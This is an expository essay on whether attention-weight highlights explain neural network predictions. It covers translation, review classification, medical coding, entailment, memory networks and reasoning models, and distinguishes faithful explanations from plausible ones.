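# Attention weights as highlights on text, and whether they explain a model's predictions

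## How attention weights become highlighted words

An attention weight is a non-negative number that a neural network gives to one position in its input, usually a word. It sets how much that position contributes to a weighted sum inside the network, and the weights at any one attention step add up to 1. Since each word gets its own number, anyone with access to the model can colour each word in proportion to its weight, which produces an attention highlight, or heat map. Researchers and product builders have often presented such highlights as the reason for a prediction. For example, when a classifier labels a film review negative and "waste" is the darkest word, the reader concludes that the model chose the label because of that word.

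Attention highlights are appealing because the model already computes the weights, so producing them takes almost no extra work, and people can read coloured words without training. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether readers should trust these highlights. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the debate.

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention because earlier neural translators compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) and did badly on long sentences. Its model keeps one vector per source word and computes a new weighted sum of those vectors before it produces each word of the translation. The paper also plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares, which began the practice of looking at attention weights.

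### From words to weights

Most of the later argument concerns a classifier, which is simpler than a translator. It reads one text, runs a single attention step and outputs a label. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes the standard version.

A look-up table first turns each word into a vector, which is the same wherever that word occurs. An encoder then turns each of these vectors into a hidden state, the vector that the rest of the model uses at that word's position. The encoder in this literature is usually a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the text once in each direction and joins the two results at each position. The hidden state at "dull" in "the film was dull" therefore also depends on the other three words.

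Next, the model scores each hidden state by comparing it with another vector, the query. In question answering, the query represents the question. A classifier that reads only one text has no question to use as a query. Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that designers of such models either let training fix the query or leave it out. Either way, the model compares every review with the same learned numbers.

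Two scoring formulas are common. Write hₜ for the hidden state at position t, q for the query and eₜ for the score. The additive formula, which comes from Bahdanau and colleagues, is

eₜ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices and v is a vector, all set by training. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by v boils the result down to a single score. The whole thing is a small neural network of its own. The scaled dot-product formula has no parameters of its own:

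eₜ = (hₜ · q) / √m

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, added the division by √m, where m is the number of entries in each vector. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance m, so with 64 entries a typical score is around 8 in size. They suspected that scores this large leave almost no gradient for training, because one position takes nearly all the weight. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the typical size back to 1. Jain and Wallace report broadly comparable results with either formula in their tests on highlights.

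A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The model then passes the weighted sum of the hidden states, Σₜ αₜhₜ, to the output layer. For a yes-or-no label, the output layer multiplies this sum by a learned vector θ and converts the result into a probability.

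Standard training adjusts all of these parts together to predict the correct labels. The training data does not mark which words should get large weights, and training does not reward weights for making a good explanation.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, the four words of "the film was dull" have scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3. Multiplying their hidden states by θ gives 0.2, 0.5, 0 and −2, where positive numbers favour the label "positive review".

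| Word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | θ · hidden state | Weight × previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| film | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| was | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |
| dull | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | −2 | −1.62 |
| Total | | 24.80 | 1.00 | | −1.56 |

The total of −1.56 corresponds to a probability of about 0.17 that the review is positive, so the model labels it negative. Highlights based on the weight column colour "dull" darkest, "film" faintly, and the other two words hardly at all.

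Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. "Dull" scores only 2 points higher than "film", but its weight is about 7.4 times as large, because e² is about 7.4. The weights are also relative. If "dull" is deleted and the other scores stay the same, the weight of "film" rises from 0.11 to 0.58, although the word is no more informative than before. Some word always comes out darkest, even in a text with no relevant words. Weights also shrink in long texts. The film reviews that Jain and Wallace used average 179 words, and in a review of that length the average weight is about 0.006, so whoever designs the highlighting has to decide how dark such a small weight should look.

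The highlighting also leaves out the two right-hand columns of the table, which show whether each word pushes the prediction towards a positive or a negative label. Reversing the sign of every number in θ changes the probability from 0.17 to 0.83, and the label from negative to positive, but the colours stay the same because the model computes the attention weights before it uses θ. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate words that count for a label from words that count against it.

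### Transformers and the choice of what to show

The classifier above produces only one row of weights, so it is clear which row to colour. The choice is not obvious for transformers, the family of models that Vaswani and colleagues introduced and that now includes most large language models.

In a transformer, the encoder itself uses attention to mix the words. The model computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position. It takes the scaled dot product of one position's query with every position's key, applies softmax to get weights, and uses those weights to sum the values. It repeats this for every position, so a text of T positions gives a T × T matrix in which each row holds one position's weights and adds up to 1.

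Each layer of the model runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The encoder of the original transformer has 6 layers of 8 heads. The models shown in *AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for visualising attention, have 12 layers of 12 heads, which produce 144 matrices per input. BERT-Large, a text encoder from 2018, has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total (Vig, 2019, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*).

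Classifiers built on BERT put a special marker before the text and predict the label from the vector at the marker's position. With the marker, "the film was dull" occupies at least five positions, so 144 attention heads produce at least 144 × 25 = 3,600 weights. Highlighting the text reduces these weights to one colour for each of the four words.

Highlighting words requires reducing the attention weights to one score per word, and *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes several ways to do this. One can average the heads, multiply them together or pick a single head, and then do the same with the layers. The word scores still have to be extracted from the resulting matrix. They usually come from the marker's row, which holds the weights that the marker's position puts on each word, but they can also come from the marker's column, or from the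 mean or maximum of each column. With H heads per layer and M layers, this makes (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible highlights for the same prediction, or 784 for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Mylonas and colleagues first looked for a combination that worked best everywhere, but the search was inconclusive, and they ended up with a method that chooses a combination for each text.

Whether we average the heads or take their maximum can change which word gets the highest weight. Suppose three heads give "film" weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6, and give "dull" weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. "Film" has the higher average, 0.43 to 0.40, but "dull" has the higher maximum, 0.8 to 0.6. Lopardo and colleagues, who study a one-layer model of this kind, also warn that the mean and the maximum can give very different highlights.

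Using a single head is no safer unless one knows what that head does. In GPT-2, a text-generating transformer, Vig found a head in which each word's attention goes to the word just before it, and another in which it is spread roughly evenly over most of the earlier words. A highlight for "dull" taken from the first head would colour "was" only because it comes just before "dull". Vig's tool lets the user choose the layer, head and word, which suits a researcher exploring a model. When a finished product shows a single coloured text, its developers have already made those choices, and its users may never learn that they were made.

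### What a reader may conclude

Suppose now that the display is honest and "dull" is the darkest word. A reader might draw any of three conclusions from it.

The most modest reading of a highlight is that the model gave that position a large attention weight. This is true by construction, but for a transformer it is incomplete without specifying which heads, layers and row of the attention matrix the weight came from.

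Most readers will go further and conclude that the word caused the output, so that the model would have answered differently if "dull" had been removed or replaced. The weights alone cannot establish this, because they come from a single run on the unchanged text. Jain and Wallace caution against highlighting words as "responsible for" an output based on attention weights.

The reader may instead conclude that the word is good evidence for the label. That claim is about English and films, so one can check it without running the model.

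A word can be good evidence for a verdict without being what caused the model's output. For example, a classifier might be trained on reviews in which the harsh critics happened to write "film" and the generous ones "movie". The word "film" might then push the output towards "negative", even though it is no reason to judge a review negative. If this model's highlight fell on "dull", it would look convincing because "dull" is good evidence of a negative review, but it would be wrong about the cause. Even in technical writing, it is easy to treat a weight as a cause. A recent monograph, *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), says the weights show "which positions the model considers relevant", which already claims more than how large they are.

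The usual terms for this distinction are faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision, and that claim can be tested. If the highlighted words were not the ones that mattered more, the heat map is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to readers.

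Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has good reason to rely on it and no way to notice the error. They argue that this may be the worst case, which seems right, because an explanation that looked like nonsense would at least make the judge suspicious. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard.

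A human rationale is the set of words, or sometimes whole sentences, that a person marks as evidence for a label. For "the film was dull", an annotator would presumably mark "dull". If a highlight agrees with a human rationale, it matches what people count as evidence, which bears on its plausibility.

The other two measures come from the model itself. Gradient importance is how much the output would change for a very small change in one input word's vector. The gradient is a vector with one entry for each entry of the word's vector, and researchers reduce it to a single number per word, for instance by taking its length. Leave-one-out importance is how much the output changes when one word is removed and the model runs again. Bastings and Filippova point out that such measures typically account for the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight records one step of it.

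The worked example shows the leave-one-out calculation, assuming that removing a word doesn't change the other hidden states and scores (a real encoder would recompute them). Removing "dull" raises the probability of a positive review from 0.17 to 0.58, a change of 0.41. Removing "film" lowers it to 0.14, a change of 0.03. "Dull" has both the highest attention weight and the highest leave-one-out score, but I chose the numbers, so this agreement isn't evidence that the two measures match in real models.

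## Highlighting words in translation, document classification and medical coding

Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a neural translator to improve its translations. On an English-to-French test, their network scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. A comparable network without attention scored 17.82. They plotted the attention weights afterwards to inspect the system. By 2018, researchers were asking a physician whether snippets with large attention weights explained a model's decisions about hospital patients.

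### Alignments in translation

The translator computes a new row of weights over the English words for each French word it produces. Bahdanau and colleagues read each weight as the probability that the French word translates a given English word, and call the rows soft alignments. A soft alignment can spread over several words, whereas the hard alignments in older translation systems link a word to particular counterparts or to nothing.

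One of their plots shows "European Economic Area" becoming "zone économique européenne", where French reverses the order. The weight for "zone" falls on "Area", skipping two words, and the weights for the next two French words move back one word at a time. In another plot, "the man" becomes "l'homme". A translator has to look at the noun after "the" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the weights for "l'" cover both English words.

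Translation is a favourable case for attention highlights because a bilingual reader can check them. The reader knows, independently of the network, that "zone" translates "Area" and not "European". Each output word also has its own row of attention weights, so the reader only has to judge one word at a time. A film review has no single correct set of words to check the highlights against, because it gets one label for the whole text, many words may support that label, and two careful readers may mark different ones.

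The evidence in the 2014 paper is thin. Bahdanau and colleagues judged the alignments by eye in four sentences, three of them drawn at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words. A bilingual reader can confirm only that the alignments are plausible. Each hidden state also carries information about nearby words, so a large weight at "Area" may bring in information about "Economic". Even so, the paper already describes a weight as reflecting the "importance" of a hidden state for the next word.

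### Words within sentences, sentences within documents

That reading carried over to classification, where there is no reference for which words should get high weights. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a network that predicts the star rating of a review or the topic of a question posted online. An encoder processes each sentence, and an attention step combines its hidden states into a sentence vector, using weights that add up to 1 within the sentence. A second encoder processes the sentence vectors in order, and a second attention step combines its hidden states into a document vector, from which the output layer predicts the label.

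Both steps use a fixed learned query, as the simple classifier does. The word-level query is a list of 100 learned numbers, which Yang and colleagues compare to the question "what is the informative word".

The network beat earlier systems on all six datasets, but attention accounts for only part of the gain. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that gives every word and every sentence equal weight, and so highlights nothing. It was almost as accurate as the full network, whose learned weights added between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points across the six datasets. On Yelp reviews from 2013, the best earlier system labelled 65.1% of reviews correctly, the equal-weight version 67.0% and the full network 68.2%.

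Yang and colleagues then collected the attention weights on the word "good" across the test reviews and split them by star rating. The weights cluster near zero in one-star reviews and rise with the rating. The weights on "bad" show the reverse pattern. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network captures how important a word is in its context.

The plots support the claim that the weights depend on context, since a fixed list of sentiment words would give "good" the same weight everywhere. They don't show whether "good" matters more to the prediction in a five-star review, because they contain only weights. The hidden state at "good" also includes information from the rest of its sentence, so a large weight there might be due as much to an enthusiastic word nearby as to "good" itself.

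In their coloured reviews, they set each word's shade by multiplying its weight by the square root of its sentence's weight, because multiplying by the sentence's weight itself would make words in unimportant sentences almost invisible. Suppose two words each have a weight of 0.5 within their sentences, and the sentences have weights of 0.64 and 0.04. The products of the weights are 0.32 and 0.02, a ratio of 16 to 1, but the displayed values are 0.40 and 0.10, a ratio of 4 to 1. This makes the picture easier to read, but a reader who takes the shades literally will overrate the second word.

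The highlights look sensible. "Delicious", "amazing" and "terrible" are shaded dark, as are "zebra" and "camouflage" in a science question. In one review, a diner wrote that they don't even like scallops, and that these were amazing. Yang and colleagues' most ambitious interpretation is that the network works out from the context that this review is positive and ignores the negative remark. But their figure shows the remark split by full stops after "i do n't", "even" and "like". The network apparently never received it as one negative sentence, and the fragments may have low weights because they carry so little meaning.

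Yang and colleagues call the better visualisation a "convenient side-effect" of a design meant for accuracy, which seems fair. They did not test whether the darkly shaded words drove the ratings. Others later did such tests, and Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports one in which removing items with high gradient importance reversed decisions more easily than removing items with high attention.

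### One highlight for each diagnosis code

In medical coding, explanation was a goal from the start, because a person who checks a suggested code needs to find the passage that supports it. Hospitals attach standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to each patient's record, for billing and other uses. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a network called CAML to predict these codes from discharge summaries, which sum up a hospital stay. Their data came from one hospital's intensive care units. The average summary had 1,485 tokens (roughly, words) and about 16 codes, out of 8,922 possible.

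CAML gives each code its own query, because the passage that supports a pneumonia code is unlikely to support a code for a broken hip. A convolutional encoder first turns each short run of neighbouring words into a hidden state hₙ. For each code ℓ, the model then repeats the simple classifier's attention step, with the dot product of hₙ and the code's query as the score and a separate output vector βₗ in place of θ. A summary of average length therefore has 8,922 separate highlights, one for each code, with about 13 million weights in total.

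This improved accuracy far more than attention had in Yang's network. On average, 71% of the eight codes that CAML rated most likely were correct, compared with 58% for a convolutional network that used one document vector for all codes, built from the largest value of each feature.

Separate queries also let CAML produce different highlights for pneumonia and heart failure, whereas the simple classifier's highlight is the same whichever label it predicts. CAML's weights still don't show whether a passage raises or lowers a code's probability, because βₗ isn't used to compute them. A passage such as "no sign of pneumonia" could receive the largest weight for the pneumonia code and lower that code's probability.

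Mullenbach and colleagues turn a highlight into an explanation by extracting the words at the position with the largest weight. For their test with a physician, they used four-word spans, which they thought were close to what a human reader would pick, and added five words of context on each side.

They drew 100 predicted codes at random from the test set. For each, the physician saw the code, its official description and four snippets from the same summary, but not which method had selected each snippet. He marked every snippet that adequately explained the code, and could mark a snippet as highly informative.

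| Method | How it selects the four words | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | Largest attention weight for the code | 46 | 22 |
| Code descriptions | Closest wording to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Largest sum of the words' learned coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | Largest contribution through the selected maximum values | 36 | 13 |

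Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment". Their results support a weaker claim. If "informative" includes the highly informative snippets, CAML's snippet was adequate for only 46 of the 100 codes. If the two categories are separate, it was adequate for 68, the same number as matching the official descriptions. With 100 codes, a score of 46 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test is too small to distinguish CAML from logistic regression or description matching. It also relies on one physician's opinion.

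The description-matching score somewhat overstates how well that method works, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the summary-code pairs for which it finds nothing. These are the pairs in which the summary shares no words with the description, about 12% of those in the test set.

The physician judged whether each snippet was good evidence for the code, which is a test of plausibility. Description matching scored about as well as attention, even though it doesn't use a trained classifier and would choose the same snippet whatever CAML's parameters were. A good score therefore cannot be evidence that a snippet reflects how the model reached its prediction.

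In one published example, for a code meaning systolic heart failure, CAML selected a passage about a leaking mitral valve, which the physician did not mark as informative. Logistic regression selected a mention of "systolic dysfunction", which he rated highly informative. But CAML may have relied on the valve passage, for instance because the two conditions often appear in the same patients. If so, the passage accurately showed what the model used, even though it was a poor medical justification, and the physician's rating did not measure that accuracy.

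*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), a follow-up on the same data, describes the highlights more cautiously. It says that attention shows which regions of the text received more weight in the final classification, and that the network's more than six million parameters still cannot be understood intuitively.

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, tested CAML against a larger set of human judgements. Medical professionals marked the evidence for each code in 150 discharge summaries. Li and colleagues compared this evidence with the 200 tokens that had the largest attention weights. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and superfluous tokens. When tokens had to match in position, CAML scored 3.1 and Gemini 2 Flash, a large language model asked to quote the evidence,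 scored 30.1.

Much of that gap probably comes from the cut-off. Their statistics imply that the professionals marked about 13 tokens per code. If each code's highlight has 200 tokens, it can score at most about 12, even when it includes all 13 marked tokens. A score of 3.1 is still poor against that maximum, but not as poor as it looks next to 30.1.

Li and colleagues also tested PLM-ICD, a later medical coder with a transformer encoder, on only the 200 tokens with the largest weights, which made up 11 to 16% of the text. Its precision fell by 10% on the 50 most frequent codes and by 25% on the full set. The highlighted tokens evidently held much of what the model needed, but they matched the professionals' marks about as badly as CAML's did (4.3), so a physician rating them would have had good reason to dismiss them.

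### Attention highlights in 2025 and 2026

*CoLa-ICD* (2026), another medical coder, still uses CAML's design, with several queries for each code, one for each medical term associated with that code. It calls the resulting weighted sums "evidence". Similarly, *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* applies the two-level design of Yang and colleagues to clinical reports, but only to words that a separate program has recognised as medical entities, so the model cannot highlight a word that the program missed.

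*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, December 2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a case, such as sections of the Indian Penal Code, and highlights whole sentences to explain each prediction. Each law has its own attention heads, whose queries come from the text of the law. The system shows the sentence with the largest weight in each of three heads. The same sentence can have the largest weight in more than one head, so a user sees one to three sentences. For the section on theft from a building, one explanation is a sentence in which the complainant finds his storeroom open and his machinery gone.

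Their encoder processes each sentence separately, so a sentence's vector contains no information from its neighbours, and a large weight on it applies to that sentence alone. However, the sentence may still have made little difference to the output.

Pawar and colleagues hope that lawyers will use the sentences to discard wrong predictions, because they think a wrong prediction is more likely to come with an explanation that makes no sense. This could work for obvious mistakes, but lawyers would still miss a wrong prediction that came with a sensible-looking sentence.

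They acknowledge the debate about attention as an explanation, and check their own highlights by removing the top sentences and seeing how the predictions change. They still describe those sentences as the ones "most responsible" for a prediction. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* also mixes caution with causal language. It warns that the reliability of attention weights is disputed, then says that attention highlights the test results or chemotherapy cycles "driving a prediction".

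*AttentionDep* (2025), which rates the severity of depression from text, shows attention weights for single words and for word pairs. "Abusive relationship", for example, gets a larger weight than either of its words. The paper notes that scholars disagree, but it at least gives a reason for showing the weights, which is that the attention weight scales the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. That is true of a single attention step, but the derivative also depends on another factor that differs from feature to feature, so a feature with a smaller weight can still have a larger derivative.

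In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts did not find attention weights particularly helpful for explaining how a model had classified research articles, though their opinion varied with how the weights were displayed.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can still get the weights. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* describes the usual procedure of switching on attention output in the transformer layers and recording the weights while the trained model makes its predictions, which does not change the predictions. The paper treats the weights as a sign of the model's focus and uses a separate method, SHAP, to measure how much each input contributed. The same access is possible with fairly large language models. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists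 Physical Status*, adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 to grade surgical patients, and kept the records on secure machines without sending them to outside commercial servers.

Fused attention kernels make attention weights harder to obtain for highlighting because they never store the full matrix of weights. These kernels combine the steps of attention into one routine on the graphics processor. They process the text in blocks, keep running totals for the softmax and return only the weighted sums. This saves memory, since a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 million weights per attention head if every position attends to all positions. A developer who wants a highlight has to recompute the weights from the queries and keys, or switch to a slower routine that stores them.

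A customer whose commercial interface returns only text can do neither, because they have no access to the queries and keys. They can still ask the model for reasons in words. Pawar and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, a closed model, which returned an explanation of up to two sentences for each law.

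## Highlighting evidence in models that reason over several steps

A model can classify a film review from a single word, but other tasks require it to combine several pieces of text. A reader who is told in one sentence that John took the milk and in another that he moved to the hallway needs both sentences to work out where the milk is. Researchers who plot attention weights for such tasks usually claim more than that a word mattered. They read the weights as a record of which pieces the model combined and, if it computes attention more than once, in what order.

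### Matching words across two sentences

Textual entailment is the smallest task of this kind. A model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) used two recurrent encoders. The first reads the premise, and the second starts from the first's final memory state, so it has a summary of the premise before it reads the hypothesis.

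The simpler version of their model computes one row of attention weights over the premise after reading both sentences. The word-by-word version computes a new row for every word of the hypothesis, as Bahdanau and colleagues' translator does for every word it produces. At hypothesis word t, it updates a running vector:

rₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢhᵢ + tanh(W₁rₜ₋₁)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at premise word i and αₜᵢ is its weight. The second term carries forward the premise information gathered at earlier hypothesis words. After the last word, N, the classifier uses tanh(W₂r_N + W₃h_N), which combines the running vector with the last hidden state of the hypothesis. The three Ws are learned matrices.

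In the plots, the word-by-word weights link "garbage can" with "trashcan", "snow" with "outside", and "kids" with both "boy" and "girl". Anyone who reads English can check these links, just as a bilingual reader can check an alignment. But Rocktäschel and colleagues picked the examples by hand from ten random sentence pairs. They also show a pair of unrelated sentences where the weights fall on function words.

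They warn that the weights need careful reading, because the model can also classify a pair from h_N, which bypasses the attention step. The network without attention got 80.9% of test pairs right, compared with 82.3% for the single-row version and 83.5% for the word-by-word version. A network can therefore classify most pairs correctly without attention, which suggests how much the model could do from h_N alone. The three networks were trained separately, so the gap in accuracy doesn't measure how much the word-by-word version relies on its weights.

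*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared a related model's attention weights with the words people had marked in such sentence pairs. The weights were only loosely related to the marks and tended to spread over many unimportant words.

### Reading a passage more than once

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, moved from sentence pairs to whole documents. They built a large collection of documents with questions and trained attention-based networks to answer the questions from the text. The question serves as the attention query, so the highlights on the document should cover the evidence for the answer.

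One row of weights is an awkward way to show a two-step inference, though. Nothing in the question "Where is the milk?" points to John, and it shares no content word with "John moved to the hallway". An encoder could carry the fact that John has the milk forward to that later sentence, but a highlight there wouldn't show the first step.

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, let the model read the story several times. The network stores each sentence i as two vectors, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for content, and turns the question into a vector u. One reading, called a hop, works like this:

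1. Softmax turns the dot products u · mᵢ into one weight pᵢ per sentence.
2. The network adds up the content vectors with these weights: o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ.
3. It adds o to u, and the result is the query for the next hop.

After the last hop, the output layer predicts the answer from the final sum. Each stored vector also includes a learned code for how recent the sentence is, but no information from neighbouring sentences.

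They tested the network on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of artificial questions with a vocabulary of 177 words. For each question, bAbI lists the supporting sentences, the ones that contain the information needed for the answer. The network did not use these lists in training, so we can check its weights against them. For "Where is the milk?", which it answered correctly with "hallway", they report these weights:

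| Sentence in the story | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Supporting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John dropped the milk. | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | no |
| John took the milk there. | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Sandra went back to the bathroom. | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| John moved to the hallway. | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Mary went back to the bedroom. | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The first hop attends mainly to the sentence in which John takes the milk. Adding that sentence's content to the query presumably adds information about John, which lets a later hop match the sentence about his move. The second hop attends to the same sentence as the first, so the three hops do not correspond to three steps of inference.

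In another published story, Greg is a frog, Brian is a frog and Brian is yellow. The network has to infer Greg's colour, and each of its three hops puts most of its weight on one of those sentences, in that order.

The stories are illustrations, but the error rates support the idea that the network needs several readings. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of hops, each on all 20 tasks. On questions with two supporting sentences, the error rate was 62.0% with one hop, 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three. On questions like the one about Greg, networks with one or two hops were wrong about half the time, and the network with three hops only 3.5% of the time. I find these figures more persuasive than the heat maps, because they come from changing the number of hops and measuring the effect.

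### What the right sentences leave out

Even if the highlights matched the supporting sentences perfectly, they would not show how the network combined those sentences. In one bAbI story, the suitcase is bigger than the chest and the chest is bigger than the chocolate. The two sentences stating these facts are enough to answer both whether the chocolate fits in the suitcase (yes) and whether the suitcase fits in the chocolate (no). Highlighting both sentences would look right for either question, whichever answer the network gave.

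A correct answer doesn't show that the network reasoned correctly either. Suppose a network has learned to find whoever last took an object and report where that person is now. In the milk story, it would attend to the right sentences and give the right answer. But if John then dropped the milk in the hallway and walked to the bedroom, the network would wrongly answer "bedroom". Changing the story can reveal this mistake, which the attention weights for the original story don't show.

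A memory network combines evidence in the additions between hops and in the output layer, and a highlight shows neither. Results on the hardest bAbI tasks suggest that a model can fail at combining evidence separately from finding it. An earlier memory network, whose developers marked the supporting sentences during training, still gave wrong answers to 64% of path-finding questions and 35% of questions about relative position.

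Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network also did badly at path finding. With 10,000 training problems per task, most versions got about two thirds or more of those questions wrong. When the researchers enlarged the vectors and applied a nonlinear function to the query after each hop, the error fell to 2.3%. At least part of that improvement probably came from the network's processing between hops.

### Attention between written reasoning steps

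Current reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer. This text describes how the model combines its evidence, but it may not match the computation behind the answer. It can also run to thousands of words, only some of which affect the answer. As the model writes each new word, it attends to the prompt and to everything it has written so far, so researchers have used attention to look for the influential sentences.

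Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used ten hard mathematics problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions average 144 sentences.

For each attention head, Bogdan and colleagues average the weights between every pair of sentences in a model's reasoning. A sentence's score in that head is the average weight it gets from later sentences at least four sentences away. In some heads, which they call receiver heads, a few sentences score far higher than the rest. They identify these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is large when a few values lie far from the others, and average each sentence's scores over the heads with the highest kurtosis. Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or check earlier work score highest,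 while calculations score low.

They compared this score with two measures that intervene on the model, resampling and suppression. For resampling, they cut the solution off just before a sentence and had the model write 100 new continuations, then compared these with 100 continuations that keep the sentence. They discarded cases where the replacement sentence meant much the same as the original. For suppression, they left the text unchanged but blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

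Resampling measures the total effect of writing a sentence, including effects through the other sentences it leads to, whereas suppression aims to measure its direct effect on each later sentence. The table gives the average rank correlation between the measures, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The last row compares effects on individual later sentences, and the other two rows compare one overall score per sentence.

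| Measures compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |

Bogdan and colleagues emphasise the consistency across their methods. Attention and resampling correlate positively in 18 of the 20 solutions, so the direction is consistent. But the correlation is weak, at 0.22, and many sentences that rank high on attention must rank much lower on resampling. Random variation in the resampled text lowers the correlation somewhat. The two interventions agree no better with each other, so we can't treat either as the true ranking. The best argument for the attention score is that it needs no further runs of the model, while resampling an average solution takes more than 14,000 continuations.

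The measures also disagree about sentences that check earlier work. These sentences receive a lot of attention, but their effect on the final answer, as measured by resampling, is fairly small, perhaps because most checks confirm what the model has already concluded.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five hexadecimal digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. This sentence has the largest effect on the answer, as measured by resampling. In one continuation, the model instead wrote "Let me think about the conversion process" there and reached a wrong answer.

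The attention scores peak at sentences that begin a calculation or state a conclusion, which divides the solution into readable chunks. Suppression links sentence 12, which casts doubt on the model's answer of 20, to a much later sentence that explains the mistake. Attention gives a useful outline of this solution, but the weights cannot show that sentence 13 redirected the model from a wrong solution towards the right one.

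A sentence's score also depends on its position. Attention weights add up to 1, so the attention from sentences after sentence 100 is divided among many more earlier sentences than the attention from those just after sentence 20, which lowers the scores of late sentences. But attention also favours nearby text, and a late sentence is followed only by nearby sentences, which raises its score. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but their only correction was to ignore the closest sentences.

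They also switched off 512 heads, over a quarter of the total. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they switched off the top receiver heads, and to 37% when they switched off mostly other heads from the same layers. Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than other heads, but this doesn't show that the high-scoring sentences are the important ones.

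Some later work relies on the attention score alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls high-scoring sentences thought anchors, Bogdan and colleagues' term for steps with outsized influence, and says that the score identifies influential sentences. That claim is too strong, given correlations of about 0.2. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) scores each step by adding up the attention it gets from later steps in each head and taking the largest total. It also finds that most high-scoring steps involve planning or checking, but this only shows that two attention measures agree.

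*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examines attention from the final answer back to the reasoning. It finds heads whose attention moves along the reasoning as the model writes its answer. The paper also warns that a long stretch of reasoning can receive a large total amount of attention because of its length.

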